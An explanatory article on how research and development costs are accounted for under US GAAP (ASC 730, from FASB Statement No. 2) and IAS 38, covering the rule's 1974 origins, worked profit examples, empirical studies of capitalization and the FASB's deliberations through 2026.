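# Research and development expense accounting and what reported figures reveal

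## What counts as research and development in company accounts?

Research and development expense is the amount a company reports, for a quarter or a year, as the cost of looking for new knowledge and turning it into new or better products and processes. In the United States, the figure follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules for financial statements set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The rule on research and development dates from October 1974, when the FASB issued its Statement No. 2, and is now codified as Topic 730, or ASC 730. It has stayed largely unchanged since 1974, according to KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025). It defines which activities count as research and development, which costs belong to them, and when those costs reduce profit. The same rule applies to drug makers, car makers and AI developers that report under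 GAAP.

### Expenses, assets and who has to publish

The research figure appears in the income statement, which shows what a company earned and spent over a period. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, compares the statement to a set of stairs. Sales are at the top. The first large step down subtracts the cost of producing what the company sold, which leaves gross profit. Further steps subtract operating expenses, which support the business but aren't directly linked to production, such as office salaries, marketing, and research on new products. The last steps account for interest and tax, which leaves the bottom line, net profit or loss.

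Some spending reduces profit only gradually. An asset is something valuable that a company owns and can sell or use to make things to sell. Suppose a firm pays 50 million dollars for a machine that will run for ten years. It has swapped cash for a machine and is no poorer that day. So it capitalizes the cost, meaning that it records the machine as an asset on its balance sheet (the list of what it owns and owes), and then subtracts 5 million dollars from profit in each of the ten years. The SEC's *Income Statement Building Blocks* calls this yearly charge depreciation for a physical asset like a machine and amortization for an intangible one like a patent. By contrast, a company subtracts an expense from profit in full in the period when it incurs the expense. The choice between the two changes when a cost reduces profit but doesn't affect the company's cash.

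A company pays for research in the hope of income years later, much as it pays for a machine. Yet Statement No. 2 treats research as an immediate expense, like rent and office salaries, mainly because the later income is uncertain.

Only some companies have to disclose any of this to the public. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposed rule, lists three routes into public reporting: listing securities on an exchange, having a widely held class of shares, or completing a registered public offering. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), the second route applies to companies with more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people who pass a test of wealth or income). People who received their shares under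 an employee compensation plan can be left out of that count, so a company can pay a large staff in stock without reaching the threshold. Reporting companies file annual and quarterly reports, which anyone can read in the SEC's online database. The number of companies reporting on the domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024.

Most private US firms have no such duty, and what they do instead is not entirely clear. Accounting researchers Petro Lisowsky and Michael Minnis found that nearly two in three private companies of medium size or above do not have audited GAAP statements, according to Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*. Their paper, *The Silent Majority*, notes that the SEC requires such statements from any firm that wants to raise publicly traded equity or debt. But in a survey of 542 finance chiefs at private firms, described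 in Lugo's *CFOs Break the Silence* (2026), most said they report under GAAP. Both findings can be true, since a firm can follow GAAP without paying for an audit, and the two groups of firms may differ. Even a private firm that follows GAAP for its bank need not publish its research figure.

### The definitions and the two lists

NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation from the US government's statistics office for science and engineering, reprints the current wording. Research is "planned search or critical investigation aimed at discovery of new knowledge", done in the hope that the knowledge will help create a new product, service, process or technique, or significantly improve an existing one. Development turns those findings, or knowledge from elsewhere, into "a plan or design" for such a thing, whether the company intends to sell the result or use it.

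Development covers a lot of ground. It runs from the first sketch of a product through prototypes and pilot plants, and it stops roughly where the factory takes over. The standard marks out the territory with two lists of examples. Activities that typically count include:

- laboratory research, and the search for uses of what it finds
- the design of possible products or processes, and tests to find or compare alternatives
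- prototypes and models built before production starts
- tools and moulds that involve new technology
- pilot plants too small to be economic for commercial production
- the engineering that gets a product ready for manufacture

The 1974 list had nine entries. The codified one has a tenth, for the design of tools that help with research itself.

Activities that typically do not count include:

- engineering follow-up in the early phase of commercial production
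- quality control, including routine product testing
- trouble-shooting when production breaks down
- routine refinement of an existing product
- adaptation of an existing capability to one customer's needs
- seasonal design changes and routine tool design
- most work on building, moving or starting up facilities
- legal work on patents

Together, the lists classify work by its stage and purpose. An engineer who bends three candidate hinges until they snap, to see which design is best, is doing development. If the same engineer runs the same test next year on every thousandth hinge off the production line, that is quality control, and the cost belongs elsewhere in the accounts. The classification often depends on whether work is "significant" or "routine", and the standard sets no numerical threshold for either.

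Two of KPMG's cases from the drug industry illustrate how accountants apply this. In the first, a company develops a generic version of a medicine that has been on the market for many years. The compound is known to work, but the company has never made it and has no approval for its own version, so the work counts as research and development. In the second, a company with approval to sell a drug in one country runs further procedures to win approval in another, whose regulator tends to approve the same drugs. That also counts as research and development, even though approval is likely. After approval, work on a drug usually stops counting, even where the laboratory work is much the same as before. KPMG distinguishes work that would lead to a new product, for instance through an additional approval, from work that only keeps an existing product compliant and up to date. It acknowledges that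 telling the two apart can take significant judgment.

The generic drug would be harder to classify as R&D under the OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments use to define R&D for statistics. Unlike GAAP, the manual has a checklist, which requires an activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

Topic 730 excludes some work, however inventive it is. Research that a company does for a customer under contract is a cost of that contract, and market research counts as selling. Processes that a company develops for its own sales or administration are also excluded, and the standard gives an airline's computerized reservation system as an example. Topic 730 doesn't cover prospecting and drilling by mining and oil companies either.

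### Which costs go in

Once an activity counts, the company has to decide which costs belong to it. Statement No. 2 names five kinds.

Personnel costs are the simplest category. A company expenses the salaries, wages and related costs of people engaged in research as it incurs them, even after the team has shown that the product will work.

Contract services are work that outsiders do on the company's behalf, such as clinical trials. The company records the expense as the contractor does the work, regardless of the billing schedule. If a fixed fee is payable on completion, the company therefore expenses it gradually before then. A drug company may have to estimate how much treatment each patient at each trial site has received by 31 December.

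Indirect costs are shared between research and other activities, like the power bill of a building that houses both a laboratory and a sales team. The research figure must include "a reasonable allocation" of these costs and exclude general and administrative costs that have no clear relation to research. The standard gives no formula, so each company chooses its own method, and two companies with identical laboratories can report different totals and both comply.

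The other two kinds are (1) materials, equipment and facilities and (2) intangible assets bought from others, such as licences and patents. The general rule that costs are expensed immediately has an exception here.

### The alternative future use test

How a company accounts for research equipment depends on whether the equipment has an alternative future use, in another research project or elsewhere. If it does, the company capitalizes the cost and records the depreciation as research expense over the years in which researchers use the equipment. Otherwise, the company records the whole cost as research expense immediately, on the reasoning that equipment with no use beyond one project has no economic value separate from that project.

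The standard does not define such a use. KPMG uses the definition in a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which has no official authority but is relied on by accountants. Under that guide, the company must reasonably expect to use the asset in the alternative way and to benefit from doing so. The asset must also be fit for that use when the company buys it, with no further development. A research project that the company has identified but not begun counts as an alternative use.

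For purchased equipment the guide starts from a presumption that another use exists. A company overturns it by showing a better than even chance that the asset will serve only one project, which was already under way at the time of purchase. KPMG illustrates this with a drug company that buys two things for the same project. One is ordinary computer equipment, which the company could use elsewhere, so it goes on the balance sheet and depreciates. The other is a testing device so heavily customized that adapting it for another project would not pay, and its cost, less salvage value, is an expense straight away. (The ordinary computer is the closer parallel for general-purpose processors that train AI models.)

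Licences and other intangibles get no such presumption, and some of the results are odd. If a company licenses a drug compound for three projects that are already under way, the compound has no alternative future use, because none of the projects is in the future. A library of molecules does have one if the company will use it to screen candidates in planned projects as well as current ones. The buyer's intent can also determine the accounting. The US Food and Drug Administration awards vouchers that speed up its review of a new drug, and companies trade them. In KPMG's experience, a buyer usually records a voucher as an asset until it commits the voucher to a particular drug, but a buyer that has already made that commitment by the day of purchase expenses the voucher.

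The test also does not apply when one company takes over another. The buyer records the target's unfinished research projects as assets at fair value, whether or not they have any other use. So the same half-developed compound can be an asset if a company acquires it by taking over its owner, an immediate expense if the company buys it alone for one project, and wage expense over a long period if the company's own chemists found it.

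The research figure includes depreciation on equipment bought in earlier years, so it can differ a good deal from the cash a company spent on research in the year reported.

Topic 730 requires a company to disclose the total research and development cost it charged to expense in each period in the income statement. It doesn't require the company to split that total by project, stage or type of cost. GRIP's *FASB issues new income statement expense rules for public companies* describes a newer FASB rule that adds some detail on certain expenses in the notes.

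### What the timing does to profit

A hypothetical firm can illustrate how much difference immediate expensing makes. Ignoring tax, the firm earns $300 million a year before research costs. It starts spending $100 million a year on research in year 1, and from year 7 it raises that spending by 20 percent a year. The research stays useful for five years, so under capitalization the firm would deduct each year's spending from profit in five equal annual parts, starting in the year it spends the money.

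| Year | Research spending | Profit if expensed | Yearly charge if capitalized | Profit if capitalized | Research asset at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 280 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 40 | 260 | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 60 | 240 | 180 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 220 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 7 | 120 | 180 | 104 | 196 | 216 |
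| 8 | 144 | 156 | 112.8 | 187.2 | 247.2 |
| 9 | 172.8 | 127.2 | 127.4 | 172.6 | 292.6 |
| 10 | 207.4 | 92.6 | 148.8 | 151.2 | 351.2 |
| 11 | 248.8 | 51.2 | 178.6 | 121.4 | 421.4 |

In the first year, expensing reduces profit by 80 million dollars more than capitalization does. The gap then narrows each year as the firm also charges part of what it spent in earlier years. By year 5 it is charging five portions of 20 million dollars, which equals its annual spending. From then on, the two methods give the same profit as long as spending stays constant.

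The two methods produce different balance sheets. The capitalizing firm reports a $200 million research asset that the expensing firm does not. The expensing firm therefore has a higher ratio of profit to assets, which makes it look like the better business even though the two are identical.

The gap in reported profit widens again when research spending grows. By year 11 the expensing firm reports a profit of 51 million dollars and the capitalizing firm 121 million, on the same sales and the same research. If research spending keeps growing at 20 percent a year, the capitalizing firm's annual charge stays at about 72 percent of current spending, so the expensing firm's profit remains lower by about 28 cents for every dollar spent on research that year. A reader who sees only the profit line could mistake a firm that is increasing its research spending for one in trouble.

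These figures depend on the assumed five-year life. With a ten-year life, first-year profit under capitalization would be 290 million dollars, and even if spending stayed at 100 million dollars a year, the two methods would not give the same profit until year 10.

Cuts have the opposite effect. Had the firm stopped all research at the end of year 6, with its other earnings unchanged, its profit would have risen to 300 million dollars immediately under expensing. Under capitalizing, profit would have risen to that level gradually, through 220, 240, 260 and 280 million, as the firm finished amortizing its earlier research. Total profit from the first year to the last is the same under both methods.

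## Why have US companies had to expense research at once since 1974?

Before Statement No. 2 took effect in 1975, a US company could report either of the two sets of profits in that table. Some companies recorded research as an asset, others expensed it, and the choice was largely up to management. *An Empirical Study of the Relationship Between Financial Accounting Measurements* (Nix, 1977), a doctoral dissertation on whether accounting affects research budgets, reports that companies that recorded research as an asset could spread the cost over as many as forty years.

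Most large companies already expensed their research before Statement No. 2 required it. Nix searched the financial statements of 182 large US companies and found 21, about one in nine, that disclosed a switch away from capitalizing because of the rule.

Companies also defined research differently. Gellein and Newman (1973), in *Accounting for Research and Development Expenditures*, reported that some companies counted as research what others counted as a production or selling cost. A typical case was the time engineers spent helping the factory or sales staff. Many companies disclosed nothing about research in their financial statements, so an outsider often couldn't tell which method a company used or how much it had spent.

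### The path to the rule

Gellein and Newman, partners in the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, wrote Accounting Research Study No. 14 for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body. They recommended that companies immediately expense the cost of continuing research programs, meaning the steady work of a company laboratory. They treated substantial development projects differently. These were large, distinct undertakings, such as the jet aircraft in their case study. They wanted companies to defer the costs of such a project, meaning to capitalize them until revenue arrived, if it met criteria including formal approval by management, technical feasibility and a reasonable probability of revenue.

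The AICPA's rule-making board was about to close when the new FASB took up accounting for research and development in April 1973. The FASB published a discussion memorandum that December. The AICPA's *Accounting for research and development and similar costs* (1974), dated 28 February, was one of the replies. The FASB held a public hearing in March, issued a draft rule in June and published the final Statement in October 1974.

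Donald Kirk, a later chairman of the FASB, explained the motive in a summary for a congressional subcommittee. According to Kirk (1985), research spending was growing fast, and companies' statements were hard to compare because they used different accounting methods. Capitalization also produced sudden losses, because a company had to write off a project's entire remaining cost when the project failed. It could then report a large research loss in a year when it had spent very little on research.

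The best record of who supported the draft is a staff analysis by the FASB (1977). The FASB had a stake in the result, since it was answering a Senate staff study that accused the largest accounting firms of dominating the FASB. Of the major corporations that took a position on immediate expensing, 34 supported it and 17 opposed it. Major accounting firms favored it six to three, while academics opposed it eleven to three.

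The staff thought opponents of a draft were more likely to write in, so support among large corporations may have been wider than the two to one in these counts. But all the corporations counted came from *Fortune*'s rankings of the largest US companies, and the staff did not analyze the positions of about 50 other businesses and business groups that replied. Smaller companies, which arguably had the most to lose, are therefore mostly missing from this evidence.

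The Financial Executives Institute and the National Association of Accountants, which represented finance executives and corporate accountants, had also initially taken positions closer to Gellein and Newman's. Both responded to the discussion memorandum by proposing to capitalize research costs that met certain criteria. The Financial Executives Institute later told the FASB it could support the draft, although it still wanted room for "reasonable variations".

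### The four methods

The Board considered four ways to treat a research cost when a company incurs it:

- expense all of it
- capitalize all of it
- capitalize it if the project meets specified conditions, and otherwise expense it
- hold it in a special category until the company knows whether the project will bring any benefit

The special category would have been reported separately from ordinary assets, for example as a deduction from shareholders' equity. This has some appeal, because nobody knows yet whether the spending has produced anything of value. The Board objected that it would change the nature of the basic financial statements and complicate the ratios that analysts compute from them. It would also have postponed the decision without making it easier, since someone would still have to judge when a project had succeeded.

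That left expensing, full capitalization and selective capitalization. The Board gave four main reasons for expensing, and they are not equally strong.

### The Board's reasons

The Board required expensing partly because the benefits of research are uncertain. Most research projects fail. The Board cited a study of several industries in which fewer than 2 percent of new product ideas, and fewer than 15 percent of product development projects, succeeded commercially. The 2 percent figure matters little for accounting, because companies drop most ideas before spending much on them. The share of money that goes to failures matters more, and the Board cited a study that put it at almost three quarters of spending on new products. At that rate, if a company capitalized everything, most of the asset it recorded would be the cost of products that later failed.

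The main criticism of the Statement, according to Kirk, is that some research does lead to products with probable future benefits, yet companies must expense that spending like the rest. The Board also acknowledged that uncertainty falls as a project advances. For example, a drug that has passed its last trial is much more likely to succeed than a molecule that has only been listed as a candidate.

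Accountants try to charge a cost against the revenue it helps to produce. The Board said nobody had shown a direct causal link between research spending and specific later revenue, even with hindsight. It cited three studies of research-heavy industries, which generally found no significant correlation between research spending and later sales, earnings or market share.

This evidence was weak because the studies were done before there was a common definition of research, when many companies did not disclose their spending. Inconsistent and incomplete data tend to hide correlations. Statement No. 2 forced companies to define research in one way and publish the total, which gave later researchers much better data. Some of them found a link between research spending and later profits.

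The Board considered a test under which a company could record something as an asset only if it could identify and objectively measure the future benefits when it spent the money. Research fails this test, but so would many things companies do record as assets. Nobody can objectively measure the future benefits of a new factory, for example, and accountants record the factory at what it cost. The cost of research is no harder to determine, since most of it is wages and supplies.

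The difficulty comes after that first entry, when the company has to decide how long the benefits will last and when a struggling project has lost its value. Gellein and Newman compared the problem to that of a patent, which has a life limited by law, although its useful life may be shorter. An unpatented research result has no such limit. Under the old practice, management estimated the period, and a longer period meant higher profit in the early years.

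The Board concluded that capitalized research costs would not help investors predict a company's earnings or the risk attached to them. It relied partly on what security analysts and other professional investors told it. The Financial Analysts Federation reported "enthusiastic affirmation" from the people it had sent the draft to.

Analysts' views deserve some weight because they use financial statements professionally, but they show which method analysts preferred, not which one predicts earnings better. Analysts also had a practical reason not to mind expensing, because the rule required companies to disclose their total research and development spending. A reader who knows what a company spent in each of the last five years can work out the capitalized figures using whatever useful life seems right. The total doesn't separate successful projects from failures, though.

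These arguments are stronger against capitalizing everything than against capitalizing selectively. A jet aircraft with approved plans, a working prototype and signed orders isn't very uncertain, and its benefits are fairly easy to connect to its costs. The Board therefore needed a different argument to reject Gellein and Newman's approach, and it chose comparability. It considered conditions such as a defined product, technical feasibility, a market and a commitment by management, but decided that no set of conditions would make companies comparable, because each condition depends on judgment. Two companies with the same prototype could honestly disagree about whether it was feasible, and a company short of profit would have a motive to be optimistic.

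This is probably the strongest argument for the rule, and because it is a claim about how managers behave, it can be tested against evidence. International accounting standards later included a version of selective capitalization, so there is a record of what companies do with the choice.

### Portfolios and purchased research

Critics of the Board's first reason argued that it applied to single projects but not to a company's whole research program, because a company with many projects can predict roughly how many will succeed. Suppose each project has a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others. A company with one project will most likely get nothing, but a company with 100 can expect about ten successes and will get between 4 and 16 about 97 percent of the time. On this view, the company should capitalize the cost of the whole program, including the failures, because that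 is what it spent to get the successes.

One of the Board's two replies was that accountants normally judge future benefits by individual transactions or projects, not for a company as a whole. That describes most accounting, but accountants do pool items in some cases. A company estimates bad debts for its customers as a group, without knowing which of them will fail to pay. Oil companies can use the full cost method, under which they capitalize the costs of dry wells along with those of productive ones. Gellein and Newman noted that exploration costs share many characteristics with research costs, but left exploration costs to a separate study.

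The Board's other reply, which is harder to answer, was that a company could not sensibly amortize such a pool because the pool would mix projects at different stages and with different prospects. The portfolio argument has another weakness, which is that pooling projects makes the number of successes predictable but not their value. If one drug in a hundred earns most of the money, the total remains uncertain however many projects the company runs.

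The choice between expensing and capitalizing research matters less than it appears to when spending is constant, because the two methods eventually give the same profit, as in the earlier example. Gellein and Newman listed a stable percentage of successful projects as a feature of continuing research, but still recommended expensing it.

Another objection is that the rules treat purchased research differently from a company's own research, as with the half-developed compound that becomes an asset in a takeover. The usual defense is that the price in a sale between independent parties is some evidence of value. The Board at first tried to avoid the inconsistency by issuing an interpretation in 1975 that extended the alternative future use test to takeovers. A buyer therefore put a value on the target's unfinished research and then usually expensed that value on the same day.

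That solution was also awkward, because it treated research the buyer had just paid for as worthless. The FASB worked on changes in the late 1990s but gave up. Its project manager explained that the staff could not make the treatment of purchased research consistent with two existing rules, according to BioCentury's *FASB trips up on R&D* (1999). In 2001 the FASB declined to revisit the interpretation until it could consider research costs as a whole, according to a staff paper from the IFRS Foundation. It never did so, and in 2007 it changed the rule only for takeovers, which created the present inconsistency.

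The broader question is open again because the FASB has a research project on intangible assets, including internally developed ones and research and development. In an invitation to comment, FASB staff reported that many people they consulted saw a significant gap between some companies' book value and market value, but disagreed about whether narrowing it would help investors. The document does not include a preliminary view from the Board. In its reply, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, asked for better disclosure first, so that investors could judge later which costs belong on the balance sheet. It also reported that, in its own survey, investors generally supported the recognition rules for purchased intangibles. At least some users of accounts therefore seem untroubled by the difference in treatment between purchased and internally developed intangibles.

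### Did companies cut their research?

Opponents of the rule feared that it would discourage research. Lenders often set conditions based on reported profit or net worth, and managers may worry about how investors will react to a lower profit. These pressures could lead a company to cancel a good project, even though the accounting change doesn't itself affect cash flow.

If the firm in the earlier example had capitalized its research and then switched to expensing at the end of year 6, after a period of constant spending, its profit for that year would not have changed, but it would have lost a 200 million dollar asset. That loss could have put it in breach of a loan agreement. In year 8, with research growing at 20 percent a year, the switch would also have cut its profit from 187 to 156 million dollars. The rule should therefore have harmed growing firms with heavy debts and had little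 effect on mature firms with little debt.

Two studies published in 1980 disagreed about whether the rule led companies to cut research. Horwitz and Kolodny compared small firms that had to stop capitalizing research with similar firms that had always expensed it, and found that the firms that had to switch cut their research. Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott made a similar comparison, mostly with larger firms, and found no such effect.

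Nix had studied the question three years earlier, using correlations and other tests on his 21 switching companies. He concluded that the rule may have affected their spending but that his results gave no "sound statistical basis" for saying so. His results are very weak evidence either way, because with 21 companies only a large effect would stand out from the ordinary ups and downs of research budgets. The figures he tabulated also run only from 1972 to 1974, while the rule became compulsory for fiscal years starting in 1975. Nix still urged the FASB to reconsider, mainly because he took other research to suggest that managers cut research spending when profits are under pressure.

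A later dissertation, Bazaz's *The economic effects of FASB Statement No. 2 on small firms' R&D*, supports the finding about small firms. Bazaz ran regressions on capitalizing and expensing firms and found that the capitalizing firms sharply reduced their research. Firms with more debt cut further, as one would expect if loan agreements were part of the reason. Firms run by hired managers also cut more than firms controlled by their owners. Bazaz found no significant difference between smaller and larger firms, but every firm in the sample had fewer than 1,500 employees, so this doesn't contradict the idea that size matters.

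Size explains part of the conflict, but all these comparisons have a deeper problem, which is that the firms that capitalized research before 1974 had chosen to, and firms with weak profits had more reason to do so. The rule also came during a recession, when weak firms would probably have cut research anyway. In 1984, Elliott and three colleagues again found that research declined at former capitalizers relative to other firms, but the former capitalizers had also been in worse financial shape. The researchers could not separate the effect of the rule from that of financial trouble.

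Some of the apparent cuts could also be relabelling. Before the rule, each company used its own definition of research, and companies may have dropped technical support and similar work from the research figure to comply.

The rule probably led some small, indebted firms to reduce their research and had little effect on large ones. Even a sharp cut at small firms would have changed the national total only modestly. Nix cited figures showing that 300 of the largest industrial companies, each with more than 10,000 employees, did over four fifths of all industrial research in 1971.

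## What happens where development costs can be recorded as an asset?

Most countries outside the United States use the international standards (IFRS) written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). One of these, *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (IAS 38, 2004), includes a version of the selective capitalization that the FASB rejected in 1974. Under IAS 38, a company always expenses research but must capitalize development costs once a project meets six conditions. It then amortizes the asset over its useful life, starting when the asset is ready for use.

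### Where research ends and development begins

IAS 38 defines research and development in much the same way as Statement No. 2, and many of its examples of development are the same. The distinction between research and development matters a great deal under IAS 38 but rarely under US GAAP, where the company expenses both. The research phase under IAS 38 lasts longer than the everyday meaning of "research" suggests, because it includes the design, evaluation and final selection of possible alternatives. The engineer who snaps three candidate hinges to find the best design is doing development under the US definition but research under IAS 38. Under IAS 38, development starts when the company builds and tests the hinge it has chosen.

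If a company can't tell where one phase ends and the other begins, it has to treat the whole project as research.

### The six conditions

Reaching the development phase isn't enough to create an asset. The company must also demonstrate all of the following:

1. Completing the asset for use or sale is technically feasible.
2. The company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
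4. The asset will probably generate future economic benefits, for instance because a market exists for it.
5. The company has adequate technical, financial and other resources to finish the work.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

Measuring the spending is the most mechanical condition to meet. The IASB notes that ordinary costing systems can often do it, and an auditor can check timesheets and invoices. An auditor can also get some outside evidence that the company has the resources for the project, such as a business plan or a lender's indication that it will provide funding.

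The other conditions depend much more on management. Only management knows what it intends, although a board resolution or an approved budget is some evidence. The company's own engineers judge technical feasibility, and they know more about the project than any auditor. To show future benefits, the company has to forecast the cash the asset will bring in, and an optimistic sales forecast is hard to disprove before the product exists. The ability to use or sell the asset varies most between industries because it sometimes depends on a decision by someone outside the company.

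A company must capitalize development costs once a project meets the criteria, but in practice it has considerable discretion because the company itself has to show that the project meets them. Managers who prefer to expense the costs can say they are not convinced that the project is feasible.

### How the date changes profit

The company capitalizes only what it spends after the project meets the conditions, and it can't later add earlier expenses to the asset. In an example in IAS 38, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process in the first year, including 900 before the process meets the conditions on 1 December. The company expenses the 900 and records the remaining 100 as an asset.

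In the second year it spends another 2,000, which brings the asset to 2,100. But the company estimates that it can recover only 1,900 from the process, so it writes off 200 as an impairment loss. It therefore charges 900 against profit in the first year and 200 in the second. Under the US rule, it would have charged 1,000 and 2,000.

If management had considered the process feasible from 1 January of the first year, the company would have capitalized the full 1,000. The recoverable amount in the example was 500 at the end of that year, so the company would have had to write off the other 500. Its charge would have been 500 instead of 900. The impairment test therefore limits how much an early date can add to profit, but it doesn't remove the incentive to choose one. The recoverable amount is also usually management's own estimate.

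The company adds to the asset what it spends after that date on materials, the pay of the people who do the work and fees to register a legal right. It leaves out general overheads, identified inefficiencies and the cost of training staff to operate the asset. IAS 38 also bars companies from capitalizing brands, customer lists and publishing titles they have built up themselves, on the reasoning that nobody can separate their cost from that of developing the business as a whole.

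### Drug makers and car makers

The same six conditions lead to very different accounts in different industries. AstraZeneca, a British drug maker that reports under IFRS, recorded about $11 billion of research and development as an expense in 2023. It says it expenses its own development spending while regulatory and other uncertainties remain, which it considers almost always the case until a regulator approves the drug. By then the company has spent most of the money, so little is left to capitalize.

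Volkswagen's automotive business spent about €22 billion on research and development in the same year, according to its annual report, and capitalized roughly half of it.

The products probably explain most of this difference. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and a company can't sell one without regulatory approval, which is uncertain. A car maker that has settled the design of its next model will nearly always build it and can estimate roughly how many it will sell. The difference is therefore not a sign that Volkswagen's accounting is loose or that AstraZeneca's research is worth less.

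Judgment matters more among companies in the same industry. Two car makers may disagree about when a new engine becomes feasible, and car makers do capitalize different shares of their spending. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a higher share means that a company is more optimistic or just that more of its models are in the late stages of development that year.

Under IFRS, the research expense of a company that capitalizes development costs typically consists of the spending that didn't qualify as an asset plus amortization of costs capitalized in earlier years. To find out what the company spent this year, a reader has to subtract the amortization and add the newly capitalized amount.

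### Does the choice inform investors or mislead them?

A company that capitalizes a project tells outsiders that it believes the project is feasible and will pay off, which they wouldn't learn if it expensed the costs immediately. But a company that needs to report more profit can also capitalize a project it has doubts about. Researchers have looked for evidence of both in Europe, where companies have had more choice about whether to capitalize than in the US.

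Oswald and Zarowin (2007), in *Capitalization of R&D and the Informativeness of Stock Prices*, studied UK companies under earlier British rules, which let a company choose whether to capitalize qualifying development costs. They measured how closely one year's share returns were related to earnings in later years. A close relationship means that investors had anticipated those earnings when pricing the shares. The relationship was closer for companies that capitalized than for those that expensed.

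French companies had a similar choice before they adopted IFRS. *The Negative Impact of R&D Capitalization* (Cazavan-Jeny and Jeanjean, 2006) related the share prices and returns of about 200 of these companies to figures in their accounts, including the amount of research and development capitalized. Other things being equal, companies that had capitalized more were worth less, the opposite of what would be expected if investors regarded the capitalized amount as a real asset. The capitalizing companies also tended to be smaller, more indebted and less profitable than the others.

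In *Capitalizing Research & Development*, Dinh, Kang and Schultze (2016) examined listed German companies that reported under IFRS, where the six conditions applied. They found that both the decision to capitalize and the amount capitalized were associated with reaching an earnings benchmark, a figure that investors compare profit with, such as the previous year's profit.

The German result suggests manipulation, but it doesn't show that any particular company manipulated its accounts. Suppose a company earned 100 million euros last year and would earn 97 million this year if it expensed everything. It also has a project that cost 5 million this year and is close to meeting the conditions. If it capitalizes that cost, it reports 102 million and beats last year. A company whose project qualified would report the same numbers as one that stretched the conditions. The pattern across many companies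 is more informative, because there is no obvious reason for projects to become feasible more often at companies just short of a target.

The British and French findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Oswald and Zarowin examined how much a share price reveals about later earnings, while Cazavan-Jeny and Jeanjean examined whether the price is high or low. If weak companies tend to capitalize and investors know it, capitalization could lower a company's share price and also make that price a better guide to the poor earnings that follow.

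The results also depend on why managers capitalize. Some do so because they have a promising project, and others because they need to meet a loan condition or a profit target. Capitalized costs should look informative if most companies in a sample have the first motive, but investors should discount them if most have the second. The studies come from three countries with different rules and investors, so there is no reason to expect the same mix of motives in each. None of them can show how the same company's share price would have moved under the other method, because companies that capitalize differ from those that don't.

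The evidence gives some support to the FASB's worry in 1974 that managers would use conditions like these to suit themselves. But contrary to the Board's other claim, capitalized research costs seem to have helped investors predict earnings, at least in the UK.

### Research projects bought from others

The large US exception to immediate expensing is unfinished research acquired in a takeover, which the buyer records as an asset. The buyer doesn't amortize that asset while the work continues, but it must check regularly whether the asset has lost value. If the project succeeds, the buyer amortizes the cost over the product's life, and if it abandons the project, it writes the cost off. The buyer records anything it spends on the project after the takeover as research expense, as usual.

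A company usually expenses a project that it buys outside a business combination, so the accounting depends heavily on what counts as a business. Under GAAP's screen, the company hasn't bought a business if nearly all the value of what it buys lies in a single asset or a group of similar assets, even if it has taken over an entire company with staff and laboratories.

Many young drug companies have only one valuable compound, so this comes up often, and the amounts can be very large. When the US drug maker Merck bought Prometheus Biosciences in 2023, it treated the deal as an asset purchase and charged about $10.2 billion to research and development. That was about a third of the research expense it reported for the year, and none of it paid for work in Merck's own laboratories. Merck's reported research expense was far higher than the previous year's, mostly because of acquisitions and licensing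 deals.

IAS 38 is more consistent here. In a business combination, the IASB treats the condition that benefits are probable as always met, because a project's fair value already reflects its chance of success. The same reasoning applies to a project bought on its own, so the buyer normally records an asset in both cases. Later spending on a purchased project follows the ordinary rules. The buyer expenses further research but capitalizes further development if it meets the six conditions.

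IAS 38 still treats purchased research differently from a company's own, but GAAP's distinction between research acquired in a takeover and research bought as a single project is harder to defend. A price agreed between independent parties should be equally good evidence of value in both cases.

### Where the two boards stand in late 2026

According to a 2010 post on Wiley Accounting Updates, research and development was a high priority when the FASB and the IASB began a joint effort to align their standards in 2002, but eight years later they had not reached agreement on it. The FASB still objected that the international treatment made companies harder to compare.

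The FASB's current work has not moved far towards capitalization either. In a December 2024 invitation to comment, its staff asked, among other things, whether the accounting for an intangible asset should depend on how a company obtained it, according to Deloitte's *FASB Requests Feedback Related to Intangible Assets* (2024). The FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025) summarizes the 43 letters sent in response. Respondents showed minimal support for a project on recognizing internally developed intangibles, and most were content with the definition of research and development. Views on how to account for development costs were mixed. Investors wanted to keep the current treatment of companies' own research but to see the figures in more detail.

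The Board discussed the subject again on 13 May 2026, but accounts of the meeting differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported that the FASB voted against adding a project on research and development to its technical agenda, the list of rules it is working to change. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reported that Board members discussed the definition, the scope of the rule and disclosure, and made suggestions for further staff research but no decisions. The accounting firm EY's *US Week in Review* (2026) also mentioned only a discussion. None of the three accounts describes an active FASB project to change the 1974 rule.

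The accounting for acquired research may have a better chance of reform. In the feedback on alignment, most respondents who addressed acquired intangibles alone wanted one treatment for them, but they disagreed about whether it should follow the rules for takeovers or those for asset purchases. The FASB's *Business Combinations and Asset Acquisitions* (2026) reports on 20 letters about the wider differences between the two kinds of deal. Thirteen supported making the issue a priority, and their suggestions included clearer guidance on acquired research projects. In July the Board discussed four possible approaches without choosing one, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds July 8 Meeting* (2026). It decided against a project to redefine a business, so the screen that made Prometheus an asset purchase remains for now.

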